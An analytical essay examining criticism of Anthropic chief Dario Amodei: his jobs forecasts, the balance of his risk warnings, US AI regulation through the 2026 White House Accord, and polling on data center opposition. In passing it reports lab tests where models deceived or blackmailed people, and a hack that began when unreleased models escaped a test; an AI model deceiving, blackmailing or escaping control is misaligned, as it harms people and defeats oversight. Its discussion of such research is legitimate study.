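Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he talked about the Jevons paradox at an Anthropic event in New York, sitting beside JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Amodei applied this to work, arguing that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and get ten times as much done.

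Whether workers keep their jobs depends on demand. Suppose AI does 90% of a lawyer's work, so that each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. If lower fees bring in ten times as many cases, every lawyer stays busy, but if they bring in only five times as many, half the lawyers have nothing to do. The argument fails once AI can do the last 10% too.

Lichtenberg called this a very different framework from Amodei's earlier one and suggested that either Amodei had changed his mind because of new evidence, or talk of a bloodbath had become too damaging for a company in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing difficult regulators. Ma notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, softened his message in a similar way while both companies were heading for an IPO. The framework wasn't new, though the timing does look convenient. Amodei had gone through the same argument in January, with the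 same 90%, as a stage that farming passed through before machines did nearly everything. He did change how much weight he gave it. In May he also immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption", which suggests that he wasn't only trying to reassure people.

Either way, on jobs Amodei had begun to do what Baker wanted about three months before Baker asked for it.

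### The odds of disaster

At an Axios conference in September 2025, Amodei also said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He evidently still considers himself hopeful. In the January essay he writes that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". The two statements are compatible, since a 75% chance of avoiding that outcome can count as good odds. But I doubt many listeners found the number comforting, coming from someone whose company sells AI.

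Amodei's January essay is about 20,000 words long and covers five kinds of danger. AI systems might turn on people, terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale, and a government or company might use them to seize power. The economy might change so quickly that people lose their jobs and wealth becomes concentrated. The fifth is the side effects of very rapid progress, such as people becoming addicted to AI. He proposes defences throughout the essay.

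He also hedges a good deal. "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," he writes near the start. He rejects the argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power, and says theory alone doesn't show that catastrophe is even probable, though he considers it a real risk. He criticises "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In his view, some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and made a backlash against the whole subject inevitable. This is fairly close to Baker's complaint about Amodei, who accepts that badly judged warnings can backfire but doesn't think his own are badly judged.

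### Was the message balanced?

Amodei defended himself in August by saying he had given risks and benefits about equal weight. He pointed to his essays and said that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is because gloomy content gets clicks.

Nobody has published a count of how much of what Amodei says, or of what the press and social media pass on, is positive or negative. The lengths of his two big essays offer a crude check. He wrote about 14,000 words on benefits and 20,000 on risks, or 41% and 59%, and a good part of the 20,000 is about remedies. On this measure his claim is reasonable. But the measure leaves out when the essays appeared, and it leaves out his interviews, which reach far more people than a 20,000-word essay does. By August 2026 the benefits essay was nearly two years old. His next big essay was about risks, and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which followed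 in June 2026, was about how slowly political institutions respond to AI. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that he was now describing humanity's situation "more explicitly and with greater urgency".

Coverage of the January essay gives some support to his complaint about selective quotation. Amodei wrote that his attempt to "jolt people awake" might be futile, and in the next paragraph that the risks of AI can be overcome. Futurism, a technology news site, wrongly reported that he had admitted his framework for defeating those risks might be "futile".

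Other coverage was fairer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) has a gloomy headline, but it fairly paraphrases the opening paragraph of Amodei's essay, and the article reports his dislike of doomerism. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, used the headline to recommend the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. These three articles are far too few to show what most coverage was like.

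Amodei also wrote that AI-driven terrorism "could kill millions" and that humanity might "succumb to slavery and destruction". An advertisement against AI could use those words without distorting them much. He set out to jolt people, so he can hardly blame editors for quoting his alarming sentences.

The hosts of *All-In* rejected Amodei's claim of balance a week after Baker's appearance. According to Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), an automated summary of the episode, they cited the jobs forecast and accused Anthropic of engineering studies to get headlines. Anthropic publishes tests in which its models deceive or blackmail people in invented situations, and these tests probably shape what the public thinks Amodei believes, even though he didn't write them up himself. A lab has good reason to look for bad behaviour before its customers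 find it, so an artificial set-up doesn't prove bad faith. But if the hosts are right to count such studies among Amodei's warnings, the warnings are more negative overall than his essays suggest.

The January essay supports part of each man's case on data centers. Amodei wrote that a public backlash against AI was brewing and that much of it was aimed at things that "aren't actually problems", such as data centers' use of water. He said data center bans were among the proposals that wouldn't address the real concerns. So he had publicly argued against bans more than six months before Baker accused him of helping the people who want them. But he did so in the middle of a very long essay, where few residents of a town with a proposed data center would see it. He also wrote that the backlash could be a corrective and, in a footnote, that it gave him hope of a consensus on addressing AI's risks.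 Baker could fairly reply that Amodei foresaw the hostility and hoped some good would come of it.

Baker is therefore roughly right about Amodei's best-known statements since the spring of 2025, but wrong if he means everything Amodei has published. The imbalance may also grow. Ma reports that in his August post Amodei pledged to avoid empty promises about AI's benefits until there are real accomplishments, and to be honest about the risks in the meantime. He mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine. This policy may be honest, but anyone who follows it will discuss dangers before they happen and benefits only after they arrive, and so will sound negative until then.

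Shakeel Hashim attacked the January essay from the opposite side in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. He agreed that it was "not an optimistic vision", but complained that its remedies were too timid. Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, yet wanted to begin with laws that only require companies to be more open. California took almost three years after the release of ChatGPT to pass such a law. Hashim thought such mild proposals made it easy to dismiss the warnings as hype. If he is right, cheerful talk about medicine would make the problem worse by giving people even more reason to doubt that Amodei means what he says.

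### Why build something so dangerous?

Mark Zuckerberg raised a related doubt on August 10, 2026, a few days before Baker's podcast appearance. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wondered why people who expect AI to take over most work and make humans matter far less would "rush to build that future". Sacks took up the same question. Zuckerberg named nobody, but Platformer, a technology newsletter, compared his remark with Amodei's January essay and an old warning by Altman. It also observed that Zuckerberg's proposals fit Meta's commercial interests well.

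The question suggests that Amodei either doesn't believe his warnings or is behaving recklessly. His first answer, in the January essay, is that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democratic countries stopped, he says, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thinks the most anyone can do is deny those countries advanced chips for a few years and use that time to build AI more carefully.

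This explains why a worried person might build AI, but it doesn't fully explain the rush. Every leading company can say that its rivals would build AI anyway, and if they all act on that reasoning, they create the race that each describes as inevitable. The answer also depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would take its place, because otherwise its work only adds one more competitor.

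Amodei's other answer is a personal one about the harm of waiting. In July 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father had died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later, Lichtenberg reported, the cure rate had risen to roughly 95%. Amodei said that this taught him the urgency of solving such problems, and that he sees AI as the way to solve problems in biology that had seemed "beyond human scale".

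Amodei told the story while explaining why he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer. He believes he and Anthropic have often described AI's benefits better than the self-declared optimists. He said he warns about the risks "because we can have such a good world if we get everything right". He also called the claim that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense".

This is a better answer to Zuckerberg. Someone can sincerely want a medicine as soon as possible and still insist on testing it. But the story supports speed only if speed doesn't add much to the danger. During a three-year delay, patients whom AI might have saved would die, but a catastrophe of the kind Amodei describes would kill those patients along with everyone else. With a 25% chance of things going very badly, even a modest reduction in that risk could justify a long wait. Amodei has to reply that no such wait is available,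 which brings him back to his first answer.

Zuckerberg's question also applies to him, though less strongly, because he too is hurrying to build something that he says could endanger people. His essay lists lost jobs, cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over superintelligence among the concerns that Meta is working on while it builds superintelligence. He has less to explain than Amodei does because he expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys and thinks that spreading it widely will keep it safe.

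## Had Amodei lost the argument over regulation?

Baker was partly right when he wrote in August 2026 that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation. Congress had passed nothing like the law Amodei wanted. But the administration, which had backed efforts to stop states from regulating AI, was by then working out how to test frontier models before their release, and Amodei counted this as movement towards his position. By the end of September, the largest AI companies had also promised to let outsiders audit them, though no federal law required it.

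### What Amodei wanted

Anthropic asked for much less in 2025 than in 2026. In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers of AI would take, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore asked for transparency laws, which would require companies to publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could use what they learned to write narrower rules later. Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois, and wanted a federal one.

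By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had arrived. He now compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified outside tester would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tester would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it could automate AI research in a way that worsened those dangers. The government could block a release only if one of these risks was unacceptable, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

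Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. Developers would have to release a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company that chooses its own evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one, so Anthropic also proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

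### What he had got by August 2026

Anthropic was on the winning side of the first big vote. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described doubts that some Republicans had been having for weeks. But the opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had collapsed just before the vote and the moratorium's own supporters then voted to remove it. Several senators who fought it were more worried about children and musicians than about frontier models.

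California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't let California stop a release. The law was roughly what Anthropic wanted in 2025, but much less than Amodei asked for nine months later.

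Preemption came back in other forms. The White House issued an executive order calling for a national AI policy, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026 members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. The White House's own proposal would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in the AI policy database AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the White House proposal by July.

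Amodei has said he would prefer a single national standard, so preemption would not necessarily be a defeat for him. He would get most of what he wants if Congress replaced the state laws with mandatory testing. Overriding those laws without replacing them would undo what he had won in California.

The administration's interest in testing was newer. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on May 21, but the White House postponed the ceremony over worries about American competitiveness. The order he signed on June 2 allowed 30 days for government review,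 down from 90, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

This was Executive Order 14409, which also tells agencies to protect the government's own systems against attacks that use AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The scheme is voluntary in form, but the National Security Agency would run classified tests, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) counts as part of the "significant institutional architecture" behind it. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through a draft of the detailed rules with companies including Anthropic on August 4, but that the White House had no plans to publish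 it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

Yet the government had already shown that it could stop a release. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market. The government worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again. Amodei had asked for a power to block dangerous models, with limits on its use, but the government improvised by using trade law against his own company without those limits.

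### Was Baker's verdict fair at the time?

In his August post, Amodei denied that events had gone against him. He said he was "very supportive" of the administration's reported approach of testing frontier models before release and open-weight models as they came close to the frontier, though he would have to see the details. He recalled that six months earlier, most of the industry had wanted to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal approach to replace it.

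Amodei was right about the direction, but he made the result sound better than it was. In June he had called for mandatory testing, and two months later he welcomed a voluntary scheme whose rules only a small group could read. His June essay had described the executive order more soberly, as an incremental move.

Sacks also remarked that Amodei mostly had not got his way in Washington. This fits Baker's verdict, but fits less well with the idea that Anthropic controlled the regulators. Sacks can answer that he accused Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which doesn't imply that it succeeded.

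Baker's evidence for his verdict was weak. He pointed out that nearly every large company except Anthropic had signed Nvidia's letter on open AI. But the letter urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and a company can agree with that and still want the government to test the most dangerous ones. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Google signed ten days after Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a federally supervised body to test models before release. It also reports that OpenAI signed while Sam Altman was talking to the White House about tools for slowing AI development in an emergency.

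Baker's other reason was the Hugging Face hack, in which an open-weight model helped with the defence. The incident shows why a defender might want a model that nobody can switch off. But it also began when unreleased models escaped from a test, which is a good argument for stricter control over how companies run such tests. Baker did not draw that second lesson, though by September many of the people running the industry were drawing it.

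### Does regulation concentrate power?

Baker welcomed the defeat he described because he thinks AI is too dangerous to centralise. On this view, whoever decides which models are safe enough to release also decides who can have powerful AI, and officials making that decision will rely on the few companies that understand the technology. They could end up protecting those companies even if they are honest, and dishonest officials could use their power to reward friends.

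Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made a broader version of this argument in July in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026). He wrote that safety debates have mostly been about keeping AI away from bad actors and too little about who ends up with power over it. He compared AI to railroads, oil and electricity, each of which changed who could build things and get rich. Rules made while an industry is young can keep those advantages in the same hands for a long time.

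Amodei described concentrating AI through regulation or distributing it widely as "a false choice". He argued in part that good institutions take power away from the people at the top. He compared regulation to the court system, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people better than mob justice does. A judge has to apply a law that everyone can read, and the losing party can appeal. A safety test could work the same way if the pass mark were public and applied to Anthropic as strictly as to anyone else.

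This is a reasonable defence of an institution that did not yet exist. The scheme Amodei faced in August had classified tests and unpublished rules, so a company that failed would struggle to show that it had been treated unfairly. Konwinski or Baker could fairly say that they were judging the existing government, and that an improvised ban on two models in June reflected badly on it. Amodei could say that this was why he wanted a law with limits written into it.

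He also argued that AI concentrates power whatever the rules are, because of scaling laws. Under a typical scaling law, a model's errors shrink by a fixed fraction each time its developer multiplies the computing used to train it by a given factor. If each worthwhile improvement takes ten times as much computing, a company that spent $100 million on its last model has to spend $1 billion on the next and $10 billion on the one after that. Most companies drop out early because they can't afford this, even without regulation.

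This explains why so few companies have built frontier models in a country with hardly any federal AI law. But it doesn't show that regulation is harmless, because a rule could concentrate the industry further. Being first is also much more expensive than catching up. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei attributes much of China's progress to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In a July post on Anthropic's website, he estimated that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones. If so, scaling laws give the leaders a short lead, and how much power that gives them depends on what they can do in those months.

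Amodei is doubtful about open-weight models for the same reason. Running a model for a million people takes a data center full of chips, and he thinks roughly the same frontier companies own those chips, plus perhaps the hardware makers. Nvidia, which organised the letter in favour of open weights, sells the chips people would need to run the models.

He is right that free weights don't make people equal. But someone who has the weights can rent chips from several suppliers, none of which can change the model or forbid particular uses of it. Customers of a closed model have much less protection. After the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June, the British government began studying what would happen if the country lost access to American frontier models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kahn. Britain also has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and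 a £500 million fund for AI of its own. Both men could use this example, because the British were worried about depending on a few foreign companies and one foreign government, as Baker would expect, and responded largely by buying computers.

### Who would the rules actually burden?

Amodei's most concrete answer is that Anthropic supports rules that spare its smaller rivals. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei slightly overstated this when he said that smaller companies were completely exempt. The law has some lighter requirements for anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever their revenue, but few startups can afford to do that. He also mentioned SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic had objected to its lower threshold.

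A threshold doesn't help a company that has just crossed it. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with the rules costs $10 million a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, while Anthropic, at its August pace of $65 billion a year, would spend about 0.015%. The smaller company's share would be 130 times as large. So the accusation of regulatory capture is weak in the case of a ten-person startup, but stronger in the case of a mid-sized rival starting to threaten the leaders.

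Stricter tests for more capable models would reduce this problem, and Amodei says Anthropic has asked CAISI and the White House for them. Such a request is hard to explain as a plan to crush competitors, because companies that are catching up would face easier tests, while Anthropic would face the hardest ones for as long as it stays at the frontier.

His answer is harder to apply to open-weight models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. The comparison fits open-weight models fairly well, since they may earn their makers nothing. Amodei would exempt the less capable ones, but he wants mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. An open model may fail a test that it would pass if its developer kept it closed.

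Sacks predicted on *All-In* that bans on open models would arrive under the guise of fairness, as regulators applied standards that open models can't meet by design (Shortform gives the argument). Suppose regulators test whether a model will help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse, check what users ask for, and ban those who keep trying. The developer of an open-weight model can also train it to refuse, but anyone who downloads it can retrain it to comply, and the developer can't take it back.

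In the Anthropic post, Amodei said that testing should settle whether open models carry more risk, and that the question shouldn't be decided in advance. He mentioned research, some of it by Anthropic, on training methods that could make open models safer. He truthfully said that he had never advocated banning them. Still, his policy could keep the most capable ones from being published in the United States, and he can't promise otherwise without knowing the test results. I think this is the real disagreement between him and Baker. It seems right to stop the publication of a model that could help a terrorist cause a pandemic, even if that reduces competition somewhat, and a model that couldn't ought to pass Amodei's tests. Much therefore depends on how good the tests are.

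Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China doesn't want AI-made biological weapons either. Without an agreement, though, an American law could stop Meta from publishing a model but couldn't stop Kimi's Chinese developer from releasing its next one.

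### "A DMV for AI"

In the same August post, Amodei said he also supported Hassabis's idea of a FINRA-like body. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation funded by American brokerage firms. It writes rules for those firms and punishes violations, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Hassabis wanted a similar body for frontier AI, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become binding.

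An industry body is attractive because it could pay more than the government, whose salaries make it hard to hire people who understand frontier models. It could also change its tests faster than Congress can change a law.

Sacks replied that any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office known for long waits for driving licences. According to Kahn, he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and said that China would not accept the same constraints. On *All-In* he added that calling the body self-regulatory was misleading, because a body that approves models before release is in effect a government agency. He also said that FINRA mainly protects big banks from startups. He would rather have companies share safety research through papers, conferences and open standards, and he thinks existing liability law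 already gives them reason to be careful.

Kahn thought that Amodei was right about the false choice. He repeated a quip by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to obey more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn accepted that big chains cope with the rules more easily than family businesses, but he thought food safety laws plainly made the public better off. He made the same point about cars, noting that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles. He also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

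Kahn shows that regulation and competition can exist together. But the comparison with restaurants favors that argument, because opening one is cheap and an inspector can check a kitchen in an afternoon. Amodei's own comparison was with aircraft, and two companies, Boeing and Airbus, build nearly all the world's large passenger jets. The cost of developing a jet explains much of that concentration, as the cost of computing does in AI, but years of certification probably also make it harder for a third company to enter the market. The point about China is also weak, because Sacks complained about delay and a rule about labels doesn't delay a model.

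If Amodei is right that the best Chinese models are a few months behind, a 90-day wait for government testing could use up most of the American lead in released models, and a 30-day wait perhaps a third of it or less. These estimates overstate the loss, because a company can keep improving its next model while the government tests the current one. Very few companies build frontier models, so the queue should be short if the government tests only those. Sacks has a much better case against an agency that tests every model.

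His complaint about FINRA is more serious. If the frontier companies pay for the body that tests them and supply most of its experts, they will have much influence over the tests. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all supported the idea, according to Shortform, and Sacks could reasonably ask why the leading firms were so keen on it. On this point, Amodei's June proposal was better than the one he endorsed in August. A government agency modeled on the FAA would not depend on Anthropic's money, and a system that assigns evaluators would keep Anthropic from picking its own.

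Sacks's alternative, liability suits, also has a gap. A suit comes after the harm, when the victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, and no payment would be large enough to compensate for a pandemic.

### The September call to slow down

The debate shifted quickly after August. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI down if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Altman, who had long favoured speed, said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He thought the industry might have to slow down to give society time to harden. OpenAI paused part of its training for two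 weeks.

On September 12 Altman publicly agreed with a new essay in which Amodei urged the leading developers to slow down now. Amodei wanted more time between major advances, rather than a halt, so that companies could evaluate each new model properly before building a stronger one. He used the Hugging Face incident to show how hard AI agents had become to control, and warned that later ones might spread "persistent bots" across the internet that nobody could remove. Musk endorsed the essay within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt one of its proposals by giving independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

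Four weeks earlier Baker had described Amodei as a man who had lost, and now two of Amodei's main rivals agreed with him. They had their own reasons, since a company that wants to slow down loses less if its competitors slow down too. Someone who already distrusts these firms could see an agreement among the leaders as another way to protect their position. But the version Amodei described in August would slow only the very best models, so it would weaken the leaders' position if they kept to it.

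### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

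Amodei signed the commitments but told reporters that they were only "a start". Sacks was happier and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Outside evaluation was close to the centre of Amodei's June proposal, and Zuckerberg and Huang had now accepted a form of it after spending July warning against concentrated control. But the companies would police themselves, with no new agency and no approval before release, which was much closer to what Sacks wanted. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

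An auditor under the accord is in a weaker position than the testers Amodei proposed in June. A company that polices itself will probably choose its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one. If the auditor decides that a model is too dangerous to release, the accord doesn't legally prevent the company from releasing it anyway. Breaking a promise to the president might hurt the company, and the government could use export controls again, as it did in June. But the next president may care little about that promise, and a company under pressure from a rival might take the risk. Amodei's proposal would put the decision in a statute, where a company could challenge it in court and a new president could not simply drop it.

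Baker's verdict therefore still holds in December 2026 if he meant federal law. The binding rules that Amodei can point to are state transparency laws, and federal preemption could still remove them. But Baker wrote that Amodei had lost the *argument*, and that looks wrong. Within seven weeks of his post, two of Amodei's main competitors had endorsed a slowdown, and an administration that had called for no new regulators had got the largest companies to promise outside audits. Baker also misjudged the July hack, which he expected to end the case for strict regulation. Amodei built his September essay around it, and Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of such failures.

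It is harder to say how much of this Amodei's warnings achieved. Altman said the breach had shaken him, and he didn't credit an essay. In June, Amodei himself attributed policymakers' new openness to what Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown about cybersecurity. Years of warnings may have prepared people to understand those events, and Anthropic had draft legislation ready when they happened. But if the hack and the new models would have moved Washington anyway, Amodei can't claim the accord as a benefit of his warnings that outweighed the harm they did.

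## Why do Americans oppose data centers?

Opponents of data centers mostly talk about water, electricity and the places where they live. A minority mention AI itself, and the published polls don't show how many of those people fear the kind of catastrophe Amodei warns about. This fits poorly with Baker's claim that the warnings had been a huge help to the campaign for bans. But people don't always tell pollsters their real reasons, and one survey from August 2026 suggests that a good deal of the hostility comes from feelings about AI.

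### How strong is the opposition?

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026, when it polled 1,000 adults on whether they would favor or oppose one in their area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed (48% strongly) and 27% were in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

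The level of opposition that polls find depends on their wording. Gallup offered two answers in favor and two against. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center also let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and a quarter of them did. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of the 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between June 16 and July 19 were opposed. In August, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults with ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers built, and found 46% opposed. Even so, data centers came last among the ten kinds of development in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), far behind warehouses and power plants. When Public First asked about land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and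 33% preferred a data center.

This opposition is recent. In August 2025, registered voters were evenly split on having a data center near them, according to a poll by the energy news site Heatmap cited in Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026). NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that a year later three-quarters were opposed and strong support had fallen from 13% to 4%. Heatmap found that large majorities of Republicans, independents and Democrats were opposed.

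Opponents have also become good at stopping construction. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in that quarter, according to Fortune (2026). The second-quarter total was lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, but those made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that quarter (TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026)). By then there were 843 groups, in every state except Hawaii.

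More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers, by Heatmap's count. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New York has put a year-long moratorium on new large data centers, and the Republican governor of Texas ordered a pause on connecting them to the grid while the state audits projects. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no data center proposals, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031 because the county is short of water.

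Opponents have also turned to ballot measures. By late September 2026, Data Center Watch had counted 17 that advanced in that year's election cycle and another ten that were proposed but did not advance. They cover subjects such as zoning, voter approval of new projects, energy and water use, noise, and financial guarantees tied to tax breaks. Danger from AI isn't among the subjects listed. Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that supporting or opposing data centers consistently decides elections.

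### What reasons do opponents give?

The most useful evidence comes from April 2026, when Gallup asked 2,054 members of its panel to explain their view of data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth were worried about local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land. A similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise.

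Jones says only that most of the remaining opposition came from general or specific concerns about AI. According to the news site Zeale, 12% of opponents were worried about jobs or AI replacing workers, 14% had a negative view of AI, and 13% had specific concerns such as misuse, ethics, privacy and relying on AI too much. These examples don't include loss of control over AI, though a person worried about misuse could have been thinking of terrorists using AI.

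These figures roughly limit how much of the opposition Baker's claim could explain, at least judging by the reasons people stated. If no opponent gave more than one of the three answers, 39% of them mentioned AI or jobs. Without jobs, the figure is 27%, and fear of catastrophe can only be part of that. Jobs shouldn't be left out entirely, because Amodei's best-known warning is about them, but people can worry about being replaced without having heard of him.

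When pollsters offer a list of concerns, electricity bills usually come first. America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns on climate change, asked people in the summer of 2026 to pick their top three concerns, and 38% picked higher utility costs while 27% picked the strain on local water. Fortune (2026) reports that in a poll of 6,872 registered voters by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, 67% cited energy bills and 59% cited the gains from AI going mainly to corporations.

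For *Data Center National Polling* (2026), ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, had Morning Consult ask 2,202 registered voters in July about six possible harms. Between 73% and 77% said they were concerned about each one. People will call almost anything on such a list worrying, so the poll can't rank the harms. It does show that secret deals bother voters about as much as their bills do, since 77% were concerned about agreements made without public input. Developers have often asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and some states now restrict this.

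The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults. When opponents explained their views in their own words, they most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". When the researchers named five factors, including the development of AI, close to 80% of opponents said that all five had influenced them. So AI matters to many opponents who don't mention it unprompted.

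The same researchers asked everyone who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. The median seems more consistent with concern about noise, traffic and a higher electricity bill than with fear of human extinction, although a person who feared extinction might still take the money if they expected the company to build somewhere else anyway.

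Politicians have a strong incentive to find out which messages work. In Ohio, the Democratic Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown, spent millions of dollars on advertisements about data centers, which called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Republican campaign memo warned that Husted could lose his seat over the issue. Baker had predicted advertisements with clips of Amodei warning of the danger to humanity. Nobody has published a count of how many campaigns ran such advertisements, but in his most quoted line, Brown attacks a local politician who welcomed data centers.

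### Is it really about AI?

Public First found the best polling evidence for Baker. It asked whether America should build more data centers and varied the purpose it gave for them. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favor and 24% against. For training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against, so net support was 20 points lower. Some respondents may have pictured a bigger building that uses more power, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an office for a new AI laboratory, which doesn't need much water, was also less popular than a data center for banking, with 34% in favor and 29% against.

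Seb Wride, head of research at Public First, concluded that the opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general". The firm's slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), show that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. They also show that when people have to choose between reasons, they choose resources and costs.

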